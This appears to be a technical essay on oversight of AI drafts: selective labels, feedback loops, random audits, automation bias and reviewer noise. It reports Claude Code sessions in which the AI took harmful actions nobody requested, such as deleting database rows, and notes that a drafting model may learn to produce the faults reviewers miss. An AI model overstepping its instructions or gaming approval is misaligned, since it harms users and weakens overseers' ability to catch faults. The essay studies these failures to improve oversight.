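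The usual theory also assumes that handing over a case carries a fixed penalty and brings an immediate answer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) drops that assumption for platforms where posts wait in line for a moderator. Its algorithm balances three losses: mistakes from learning on a selected set of posts, harm from posts nobody reviews, and delay when the queue gets long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* also accounts for delay, and in its model the label arrives only after the expert has dealt with the case.

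At 48 seconds each, one reviewer at the shop can handle 75 drafts an hour. If the classifier flags 90 an hour, 60 drafts will be waiting after four hours, and the next customer will wait 48 minutes. Each extra draft in the queue also delays those behind it by 48 seconds. If 60 more drafts arrive before the queue clears, those delays total 48 minutes. At $3 an hour for customers' time, that adds $2.40 to the $2 cost of a review, for a total of $4.40. Reviewing the refund promise is worth $8 before cost, so it should still go to a person. A draft whose review is worth $3 was worth checking in the morning, but reviewing it now would cost more than it gains.

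### Score bands at The New York Times

The New York Times comment section is an example of using scores to choose what to review. Until 2017, 14 moderators read about 12,000 comments a day, and only about 10% of articles were open to comments. The paper then introduced Moderator, which it had developed with Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day* reported that Moderator learned from 16 million comments that staff had moderated by hand over ten years.

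Moderator was an approval classifier that estimated how likely the paper's staff were to reject each comment. Bassey Etim, who ran the comments desk, told Poynter (2017) that the system plotted comments as dots on a histogram. Moderators could then review one band of scores at a time instead of working in order of arrival. In an example from Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming* (2017), moderators check the comments with a 17% to 20% likelihood of rejection, then set a rule that publishes everything from 0% to 20%.

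This saves a lot of reading. If the scores put comments in the right order, the band just below the cut-off contains the worst comments the rule will publish, so if those are acceptable, everything below them should be too. The argument fails for comments that score far too low. *New York Times Opens Up Comments With Google-backed AI* (Roberts, 2017) reported that Jigsaw's tool sometimes missed modern slurs during trials. A slur that the model doesn't recognize might score 3%, and nobody checking the 17% to 20% band would see it. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) describes moderators sampling from different sections of the histogram, which would give them some chance of finding such comments.

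Etim explained the later practice in an interview, Community Signal's *How The New York Times is Building Thoughtful Comment Sections*. For business stories, for instance, the desk might start by automatically approving the most harmless 10% of comments, then check the effects for a while before trying 20% and then 25%. People made every rejection because, Etim said, the model tended to give worse scores to comments that mentioned underrepresented groups, even when the writers were describing themselves. In an example he called a huge simplification, "I am a man" might be 98% likely to be approved and "I am a black woman" 82%.

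Leaving rejections to people protects those commenters from automatic removal, though their comments may still wait longer. But an automatically approved comment has no human decision attached, so if the log stores it as an ordinary approval, the next model will learn from the previous model's prediction as if it were a moderator's decision. The support desk should keep automatically approved drafts out of the labels, as it does with approvals by timeout.

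According to Digital Trends, Moderator approved around 20% of comments at launch. The New York Times hoped to open 80% of its articles to comments by the end of 2017. *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* (Adams, 2018), a post by a Jigsaw product manager, said that the number of articles with comments had tripled. Rajadesingan later compared 12 months before the change with 12 months after it, using 79,824 articles. After adjustment for factors such as article length, the share of articles with comments rose from 8.8% to 24.8%, or from 11.9% to 26.9% for articles on contentious social issues. This fits the reported tripling but is well below the 80% target.

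The quality of published comments hardly changed. On social-issue articles, the share that a classifier judged likely to be rejected went from 27.3% to 26.9%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because that classifier had learned from the same newspaper's moderation decisions and may have been closely related to the one in Moderator. If Moderator scored some kind of bad comment too low, the study's classifier could easily have done the same. Two annotators checked the classifiers for other qualities, such as spam and obscenity, on 200 comments. Rajadesingan also warns that the comparison is only correlational, since the newspaper's readership and the political news changed over the same years.

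Moderator's current status is unclear. The New York Times' *The Comments Section*, an undated help page, says that staff moderate comments with the help of technology but doesn't name it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective, the scoring service Moderator was connected to, will stop after December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. Researchers have also relied on Perspective, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat its closure as the loss of a measurement tool. A desk that uses an outside service to select drafts should save each score when it receives it, because it may not be able to compute the score again.

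### Two kinds of missing label

Rajadesingan could see only the comments that moderators had published. If the quality of those comments stayed the same, the quality of submissions may also have stayed the same, or it may have fallen while moderators became stricter. The rejected comments would have shown which happened.

Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail decisions, the main example in a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial or commit another crime if released. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done, so court records show these outcomes only for people who were released. A model trained on those records has little information about the people judges considered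 too risky to release.

In child welfare, the gap is on the other side. As *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, appear only for cases that staff selected for investigation. A support desk has both gaps at once, because review produces one kind of label and release produces the other:

| What happened to the draft | Reviewer's decision | Customer's response to the draft |
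|---|---|---|
| Sent without review | Missing | Observable |
| Approved unchanged | Recorded | Observable |
| Edited, then sent | Recorded | Missing, because the customer saw the final text |
| Rejected | Recorded | Missing |

If reviewers stop every reply that offers a discount to an angry customer, the desk will never learn whether such replies would have worked. It also can't treat a customer's satisfaction with a rewritten reply as evidence that the original draft was good.

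Missing decisions can leave the overall rejection rate very uncertain. Suppose the desk handles 10,000 drafts, reviews the 1,000 that the classifier flags, and rejects 100 of them. Without further assumptions, reviewers could reject anywhere from none to all of the other 9,000 if they saw them, so the share of all drafts they would reject could be anywhere between 1% and 91%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the labelled cases are enough to recover what could be learned if every case were labelled. The first is that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded information don't differ in any way that affects the label. The second, called strict overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled and some chance of not being labelled.

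Staff who pick drafts themselves can break the first condition. An employee might open a reply because she remembers the customer's angry phone call, which isn't in the record. The reviewed drafts then have more faults than unreviewed drafts that look identical to the classifier. The paper raises this problem for judges, who may also know things that aren't in the recorded data. In that case, it offers a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

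A fixed threshold avoids the problem of hidden information, because the score alone decides what people review and the score is on record. But every draft above the threshold gets a label and none below it does, so there is no overlap. A developer can't correct the sample by giving more weight to low-scoring reviewed drafts, because there aren't any. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn more generally that standard corrections for a biased sample often fail here, even when no hidden information influenced the selection.

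De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps by using cases on which experts consistently agree. If reviewers have rejected all 50 drafts that would have sent one customer's address to another, the developer can reasonably label such drafts as harmful, although no customer ever received one. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a method of this kind in simulations modelled on child-maltreatment hotlines, where an outcome was visible only if a person had selected the case for investigation. Combining experts' decisions with observed outcomes performed best in every simulation except the method's known failure case. However, experts can agree and still be wrong. If everyone at the shop learned the same wrong returns rule in training, they will consistently reject correct drafts, and this method would treat those rejections as correct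 labels.

### How a small difference can take over the queue

Missing labels do more damage when a model helps choose what gets labelled next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem mathematically for software that decides where to send police. The same analysis applies to a desk that decides which topics to review.

In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn, which makes another visit more likely. They add nothing for the area they didn't visit, however much crime there was.

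Suppose both areas have the same crime rate. The long-run share of visits to each area then depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The officer could end up spending 90% of days in A, or 90% in B, without the system ever detecting that the crime rates are the same.

Now suppose that a visit discovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

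0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

This chance is 52.4% when half the balls belong to B, 62.3% when 60% do, and 90.8% when 90% do. It is always a little higher than B's current share, so the share tends to keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share eventually reaches 100%, so the officer ends up going only to B, although A has almost as much crime.

The drift can take a long time. In a rough calculation that ignores chance and starts with one ball of each colour, B has about 2,000 balls when A reaches 1,000, after some 28,000 visits. A small desk with two similar topics might never notice the drift. With rates of 10% and 30%, it would be much faster, and B would have 1,000 balls by the time A had ten.

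At the desk, A and B could be delivery questions and returns questions, and a discovered crime would be a fault that a reviewer found. Customer complaints correspond to crimes that residents report, because they arrive whether or not anyone reviewed the draft. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. Their formula gives these long-run results when complaints reflect the true fault rates of 10% and 11%:

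| Weight of complaints in the data | Share of reviews that go to delivery questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The correct share, in proportion to the faults, is 48%, and even a moderate number of complaints brings the desk fairly close to it. But the calculation assumes that customers report both kinds of fault equally well. Many customers, like the one who would have paid postage on her broken lamp, can't tell that a reply is wrong, so complaints about late parcels will probably be more common than those about a misquoted policy.

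The urn model makes the simplifying assumption that only discoveries are counted. A desk that also counts its reviews can calculate fault rates, and would see that 10 faults in 100 delivery reviews (10%) and 110 faults in 1,000 returns reviews (11%) are nearly the same rate. This helps only while the desk keeps reviewing both topics. Once the classifier stops flagging delivery replies, their measured fault rate stops changing. If the drafting model then starts naming the wrong courier, no reviewer sees the mistake, no rejection enters the log, and the retrained classifier keeps giving those drafts low scores.

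Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a random area each day would learn the true rates. A desk that chose all its reviews at random would miss too many serious faults, but it can choose some of them that way.

### Auditing the drafts that nobody flagged

In a random audit, people review drafts chosen by chance, regardless of the classifier's score. At the desk with 10,000 drafts, staff review all 1,000 flagged drafts and reject 100. Suppose they also audit 450 of the 9,000 unflagged drafts (5%) and reject nine. For simplicity, this example counts only outright rejections as faults.

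Nine looks like a small number next to 100. But each audited draft stands for 20 unflagged ones, since its chance of selection was one in 20:

| | Flagged drafts | Unflagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10,000 × 10% = 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 450 |
| Rejected | 100 | 9 |
| Weight of each reviewed draft | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated faults | 100 | 180 |

By this estimate, the unflagged drafts contain more faults than the flagged ones. The classifier finds 100 of the 280 faults, a recall of 36%. Without the audit, the log would contain only those 100 faults, all in flagged drafts, and recall would appear to be perfect. Adding the audited drafts without weights would overstate the fault rate at 7.5% (109 of 1,450), when the weighted estimate is 2.8% (280 of 10,000).

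Nine rejections are too few for a precise estimate. At 95% confidence, the unflagged pile could contain about 80 to 340 faults, so recall could be between 23% and 55%. The desk can be sure that the classifier misses a large share of faults, but not yet that the unflagged pile has more of them than the flagged one.

Each draft's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, so the chances don't have to be equal. With the same 450 audits, the desk could check 200 of 1,000 unflagged refund replies, each with a weight of 5, and 250 of the other 8,000 drafts, each with a weight of 32. This gives a more precise estimate for refund replies, where mistakes cost the most, and a rougher one for the other drafts. Every kind of draft needs some chance of selection, and staff have to choose drafts at random. If they audit the first 450 drafts of the week instead, the sample will cover only Monday morning.

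The same weights can also be used to train the classifier. The nine audited rejections then count as 180 examples and the 441 others as 8,820, so the training data again resemble the drafts that the classifier will receive. But one careless decision in an audit now counts 20 times. A developer might limit the largest weights during training, which makes the classifier more stable but slightly biased, and keep the full weights for measuring recall.

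At $2 each, the 450 audits cost $900. If each of the nine faults would have done $50 of harm, the audits save $450, and the other $450 pays for information. The desk can use that information to check whether its threshold is in the right place, and it includes the classifier's only examples of faults that it scored too low.

Rajadesingan's study includes a small audit of this kind. To find articles on social issues, he selected articles by keyword and then had a language model check them, which left 8,850 of the 79,824. Annotators also checked 100 random articles that matched none of the keywords and found only one about a social issue. He concluded from this that the keywords missed very little. But up to about 71,000 articles could have matched no keyword, and 1% of that is around 700 missed articles. One in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of just over 5%, which would be nearly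 3,900 of the 71,000.

### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the staff had audited 450 unflagged drafts and rejected none. The fault rate might be zero, or it might be low enough for a sample of 450 to miss. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no faults in n random drafts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

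p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 450 clean audits, the limit is about 0.67%, so the 9,000 unflagged drafts could contain 60 faults. The desk would need 3,000 audits with no serious faults to show that such faults occur in fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged drafts. At 48 seconds each, those audits would take 40 hours.

These calculations assume that auditors notice every fault. If their detection rate is d, they find faults at a rate of p × d, and the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). With a detection rate of 0.8, the limit from the 450 clean audits rises from 60 faults to 75. At 0.2, it rises to 300. The weighted estimate is also divided by d, so with a detection rate of 0.8, nine rejections give an estimate of 225 faults in the unflagged pile instead of 180.

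The detection rate may also be lower in audits than in ordinary review. Staff who know a draft comes from the unflagged pile have reason to expect it to be fine, so the screen should not show them why they received it. More audits can make up for a detection rate of 0.8, or even 0.2, if the desk knows the rate, but they can't make up for a rate of zero. If a draft quotes a warranty term that no reviewer can look up, even 3,000 approvals can't be used to estimate how often that term is wrong.

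## Approvals given without attention

A reviewer who approves a draft may have checked it and found it sound, noticed a fault but thought it too minor to hold the draft back, or clicked without reading. The review record is the same in each case, so a classifier trained on these records treats every approval as evidence that the draft was fine.

The detection rate for a given kind of fault is the product of three shares:

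detection rate = drafts read × faults noticed in those drafts × noticed faults stopped

Two invented teams at the support desk could arrive at the same rate in very different ways:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts read | 20% | 80% |
| Faults noticed in drafts they read | 85% | 20% |
| Noticed faults they stopped | 80% | 85% |
| Detection rate | 13.6% | 13.6% |

Team A hardly reads anything, so a shorter queue might help. Team B reads most drafts but doesn't know the policies well enough to see what is wrong, and would gain more from seeing the policy on screen. A developer who has only the two logs can't tell the teams apart. The 13.6% rate comes from an experiment, though it may look too low to be realistic.

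### One dangerous command per tester

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts for the commands Claude Code proposed. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Participants knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

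Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

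A log of these decisions would contain 910 dangerous commands labelled as approved. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit could explain the fall, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session.

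The artificial setting could have skewed the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The results also don't include how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped in the same sessions, and a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%.

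Anthropic had an interest in the result, too, because it reported the study in the announcement of a product change that the study supports. The announcement doesn't explain how the dangerous commands were chosen. If they came from categories that the classifier's written rules already cover, the comparison favoured the classifier. This matters less for the human figure, provided the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says. The 13.6% figure isn't a reliable estimate of a support desk's own detection rate, but it is a good reason to measure that rate before assuming it is much higher.

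### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would still approve 99.9% of commands.

Plans offer a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. But users are likely to have opinions about the choices in a plan, and may reject it only because they want a different approach. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if they read every command carefully.

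Many commands run without prompting the user. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands skip the prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the commands that still prompt. If people write rules for the commands they trust, the remaining ones should be more doubtful, yet users still approve nearly all of them.

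Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the gap is weak evidence for the classifier. The 6.3% is still a sign that inattentive approval isn't confined to paid testers with nothing at stake.

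### Doctors and annotators

Psychologists call this problem automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have both overlooked problems that automated systems failed to flag and followed the systems' wrong advice. A reviewer of drafts can make either mistake, by failing to add a warning the draft left out or by approving a wrong postage rule. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

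The study closest to support-desk work is a 2025 simulation by Biro and others in *npj Digital Medicine*, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from one hospital system each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit the drafts before sending them, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

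On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The doctors were working in their own field on text they could have written themselves. They detected about a third of the errors, well above the testers' 13.6%, but this is a rough figure based on 20 doctors and four errors. The share of faulty drafts was also high, at more than one in five, and doctors who meet errors less often in practice might look for them less.

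In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on what makes reviewers correct a suggestion. They asked 2,784 people to check AI-labelled suggestions for carbon dioxide figures taken from tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply the value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect.

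Beck and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, which they had measured in a survey a week earlier. Sceptical participants caught errors more reliably. The participants were crowdworkers extracting numbers, so the result may not apply to people responsible for their own customers. But the effect of extra work matters for any support desk, because editing a reply nearly always takes longer than approving it.

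### What missed faults do to the scores

Suppose reviewers at the shop see 10,000 drafts, of which 100 have serious faults. They reject 300 drafts (3%), including about 14 of the 100 with serious faults (13.6%). The other 286 rejections are of drafts without a serious fault, or 2.9% of those 9,900 drafts. Apart from the 13.6% detection rate, these figures are illustrative.

In this log, an approval is almost no evidence that a draft is safe. A draft has a 1% chance of a serious fault before review and a 0.89% chance (86 in 9,700) after approval. A rejection is somewhat stronger evidence of a fault, since it raises the chance to 4.5%.

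Suppose that the approval classifier can distinguish serious faults perfectly from everything else, and that its scores match the reviewers' decisions. It will give each serious fault a score of 0.136 and every other draft 0.029. This ranks all 100 serious faults above every other draft, but a threshold of 0.5 or even 0.3 would flag nothing.

An ordinary test would make this classifier look useless. Its AUC would be 51.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, because 286 of the 300 rejected drafts have no serious fault. The classifier correctly gives those drafts low scores, but these scores would reduce its AUC because the drafts were rejected.

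Missed faults also increase the time needed to collect rejections. At a detection rate of 13.6%, collecting 120 rejected examples of serious faults takes about 88,000 reviews (nearly 1,200 hours), compared with 12,000 reviews (160 hours) if reviewers caught every fault.

### When the ranking survives

There is a general result behind the first part of this example. Let p be the chance that a draft has a serious fault, d the detection rate, and f the rate at which reviewers reject drafts without a serious fault. A classifier that predicts reviewers' decisions perfectly will give the draft this score:

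score = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, study labels that are wrong at a rate depending only on the true class. Here, that means d is the same for every serious fault and f is the same for every other draft. As long as d is larger than f, the score rises with p, so sorting drafts by score also sorts them by their true chance of a fault. Menon and colleagues also prove that the AUC measured on the faulty labels rises in a straight line with the true AUC. Of two classifiers, the one with the higher AUC on the log therefore also has the higher true AUC, even if both log figures are close to 50%.

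The threshold doesn't survive. A draft with a 50% chance of a serious fault gets a score of (d + f) / 2, which is about 0.08 in the example. A desk that knows d and f can turn any score back into the chance of a fault:

p = (score − f) / (d − f)

A score of 0.05 looks negligible, but it corresponds to a 20% chance of a serious fault.

A desk that doesn't know d and f can still flag every draft that scores above the overall rejection rate, here 3%. In the example, these are the drafts with more than the average 1% chance of a serious fault. This threshold minimizes the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, however many faults reviewers miss. Menon and colleagues show that this average is essentially the only measure a developer can optimize without knowing something about reviewers' errors. The measure ignores differences in harm, so the threshold is only a starting point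 for a desk that sends out both refunds and greetings.

### Why the guarantee fails in practice

The result holds only if reviewers are equally likely to notice every serious fault. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 faults are obvious, such as a refund of $5,000 for a $50 lamp, and reviewers catch 42% of them. The other 70 are subtle, such as a misquoted warranty term, and reviewers catch 1.4% of them. The overall detection rate is still 13.6%.

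| Kind of draft | Drafts | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious serious fault | 30 | 12.6 | 0.420 |
| No serious fault | 9,900 | 286.4 | 0.029 |
| Subtle serious fault | 70 | 1.0 | 0.014 |

The subtle faults now rank below ordinary drafts. Reviewers working down the list would read all 9,900 drafts that have no serious fault before they reached the first misquoted warranty. They would find these faults sooner by choosing drafts at random. The problem could also grow, because a drafting model trained to win approval may come to produce more of the faults that reviewers let through.

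Testing on logged decisions wouldn't expose the problem. Against this log, the classifier that ranks subtle faults last has an AUC of 52.2%, while one that correctly identified all 100 serious faults would get 51.8%. A developer choosing between them on this test would pick the wrong one.

More data doesn't help either. The classifier has correctly learned that people seldom reject replies like these, and another 10,000 records from reviewers with the same habits would only increase its confidence.

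Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyze the case where the error rate depends on the item as well as its class. The formula for the score is the same, but d and f can now differ from draft to draft, so the score is no longer guaranteed to rank drafts in the right order. They prove that the order is still correct under certain conditions, mainly that mistakes are most common on borderline cases and become rarer as the true answer becomes clearer. That is plausible for people telling apart similar handwritten digits, but it fits the misquoted warranty poorly, because an expert would be certain of the fault and the reviewers miss it almost every time.

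Menon and colleagues also show that 0.5 remains the right threshold if, on each item, people are wrong less than half the time and equally likely to err in either direction. Reviewers who miss 86% of serious faults and wrongly reject 3% of other drafts are far from meeting either condition.

Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that detection varies from item to item. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, and session length probably doesn't explain it, because the classifier's rate didn't change over a session. Some commands seem to have been harder for both the testers and the classifier to catch. This is a problem for a desk that relies on people to catch what its classifier misses.

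The doctors' results suggest the opposite. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the error. The average miss rate was 66.6%, close to that minimum, so all four errors must have been about equally hard to catch. Four errors are too few to show that this is typical.

Reviewers may also catch more faults in one kind of draft than another for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If they leave refund replies until the end of the day, they may catch 5% of the faults in them, compared with 17% in the delivery replies they read first. The classifier would then score a serious refund fault at about 0.05 and an equally serious delivery fault at about 0.17.

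Rejections of sound drafts are also a problem, because in a real log many of them follow a pattern that a classifier can learn, such as a dislike of long apologies. The simple theory assumes they are random. Rejections of sound drafts make up 95% of all rejections in the example, so a classifier can improve its test results far more by learning to spot long apologies than by learning to spot serious faults. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected automatic suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked from scratch, whose errors were closer to random.

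### Planted test items

A desk can measure its detection rate by planting known faults, as the studies of the testers and the doctors did. Someone adds a fault to each of several past drafts and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The software records the reviewer's decision on each one and intercepts the replies before they reach customers.

Reviewing 200 drafts with planted faults takes about 2 hours 40 minutes at 48 seconds each, plus the time to write them. If reviewers catch 27, the estimated detection rate is 13.5%, with a 95% range of about 9% to 19%. This is enough to show that an approval is weak evidence that a draft has no faults. The estimate can also be used as the detection rate, d, to turn scores back into chances of a fault and to correct the results of a random audit for faults the auditors missed.

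Which faults the desk plants matters more than how many it plants. If it plants only absurd refunds, it will measure a detection rate of 42%. Dividing the 14 serious faults that reviewers rejected by 0.42 gives an estimate of about 33 serious faults in the 10,000 drafts, when there are really 100. The desk should instead plant several kinds of fault and calculate a detection rate for each. Customer complaints are a good source because they include faults that reviewers missed, but the test still can't include faults that nobody at the shop has recognized.

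The tests may also change what they measure, because staff who know that the queue contains planted faults will probably read more carefully, at least for a while. This helps customers, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue, and approvals from before they began may be worth less. It seems fair to tell staff that tests take place but not when. Anthropic's testers had a similar warning and still missed most of the commands.

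The record should mark every planted draft. These drafts have labels that don't depend on a reviewer's attention, so a developer may want to train on them, particularly for subtle faults. But if the same person writes all of them, the classifier may learn to recognize that person's style instead of the fault. Any calculation of how common faults are should exclude planted drafts, since the desk chose how many to plant.

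### Weighting labels by reading time

The review record includes the time taken, so a developer might give less weight to fast approvals. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read a 120-word draft, so an approval after three seconds could count as a tenth of a label.

Giving quick approvals less weight can distort the scores badly. Suppose reviewers reject ten of 1,000 delivery replies and ten of 1,000 warranty replies, but approve the delivery replies in three seconds each and the warranty replies in 30. After weighting, the 990 delivery approvals count as 99, and the average score for delivery replies rises from 1% to about 9%. The score for warranty replies stays at 1%. The desk would move its reviews to delivery replies, even though the warranty approvals could easily be worse evidence if staff read every reply carefully but had no way to check the warranty terms.

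Reducing the weight of fast rejections too would discount some of the most reliable labels in the log, such as the rejection of a $5,000 refund for a lamp, which a reviewer can spot in two seconds.

Timing is more useful when compared with the results of tests that use drafts with planted faults. The developer should measure the reviewer's pace on the surrounding drafts, because catching a fault takes extra time and would make the planted draft itself look slow. If reviewers catch almost no planted faults when they spend under five seconds a draft, the developer can leave out all decisions from those stretches, including rejections. Those drafts then count as unreviewed, and the desk needs to check that the remaining records still cover every kind of reply.

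### Reasons, second readers and shorter sessions

If reviewers must give a reason for each rejection, the developer gets better labels for the faults they catch, but they may catch fewer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, requiring extra work for corrections made people accept more errors. Wikimedia's user tests suggested that a list of reasons made people think harder, but editors could close the list without choosing one. Choosing from a dropdown is also much less work than finding the right figure in a table, so the effect at a support desk may be small. The desk could test this by requiring reasons from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted faults each half catches.

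Asking for a reason on approvals as well would remove the incentive to approve. But giving reasons for 9,700 approvals would take about eight hours at three seconds each, and staff would soon learn to click the first option. Asking about one approval in 20 would take less than half an hour. Reviewers could say whether they checked the facts, let a minor fault pass, or only skimmed the draft. They may not answer honestly, but a separate button for "minor fault, sent anyway" would at least distinguish those approvals from those where the reviewer saw nothing wrong.

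Adding a second, independent reviewer raises the chance that at least one catches an obvious fault from 42% to 66%, but raises it only from 1.4% to 2.8% for a subtle fault. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between people can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same suggestion, so two approvals of the same draft are weaker evidence than they seem.

Shorter sessions are worth trying because the detection rate falls from 17% early in a session to 5% later, but the gain may be limited. If every reviewer worked at the early-session rate, the desk would catch 17 of 100 serious faults instead of about 14. For a refund promise with a 2% chance of a $500 mistake, a review would then prevent $1.70 of harm on average, less than the $2 it costs. The desk would have to raise detection above 20% for such reviews to be worth their cost. Displaying the order total and the refund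 limit next to the draft might achieve this.

If the record includes how many drafts the reviewer had already handled, the developer can also correct for session length by giving the classifier that number as an extra input during training. When the classifier scores a new draft, the developer sets the number to zero, so that the score estimates what a reviewer would do at the start of a session. A refund reply no longer gets a low score just because staff usually read refunds last. This works only if each kind of draft appears both early and late in sessions, and the simplest way to ensure that is to shuffle the queue.

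## Differences between reviewers and changes in their standards

Careful reviewers can still make different decisions about the same draft. Suppose one reviewer at the shop rejects a refund reply that a colleague would have approved. The log entry doesn't show why they differ. She may be inconsistent, and would approve the same reply next week. She may be stricter than her colleague about every kind of draft. Or she may be biased against refund replies, or replies to new customers, and reject them more often than their faults justify.

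How differences between reviewers affect a classifier depends on their cause. Random inconsistency makes the scores noisier, but much of it averages out over many records. Differences in strictness do little harm if every reviewer gets the same mix of drafts, but a lot if they don't. Bias shared by several reviewers doesn't average out, because it always moves the scores for the same kind of draft in the same direction.

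### Two committees for the same papers

Measuring inconsistency between reviewers requires two groups to judge the same items without seeing each other's decisions. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has done this twice. In 2014, its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that any paper had a second copy.

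| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly lower, but it counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, which is very close to the 2014 rate. Random decisions would have led to disagreement on 38.7%.

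Much of the disagreement was over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers described a paper that could have been either accepted or rejected, and in only 7% did they say the other committee had been right. In some cases, though, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

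The rarer decision was less repeatable. In 2021, a second committee reversed 51% of acceptances but only 15% of rejections. For the 3% of papers that one committee chose for special presentation, the other committee made a different choice 89% of the time. The two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethical concerns, with only three in common. At a support desk, rejections are the rarer decision. Spotting a wrong refund is less subjective than choosing an exciting paper, so the desk's reviewers should agree more often than these committees did, but their rejections will probably still be less repeatable than their approvals.

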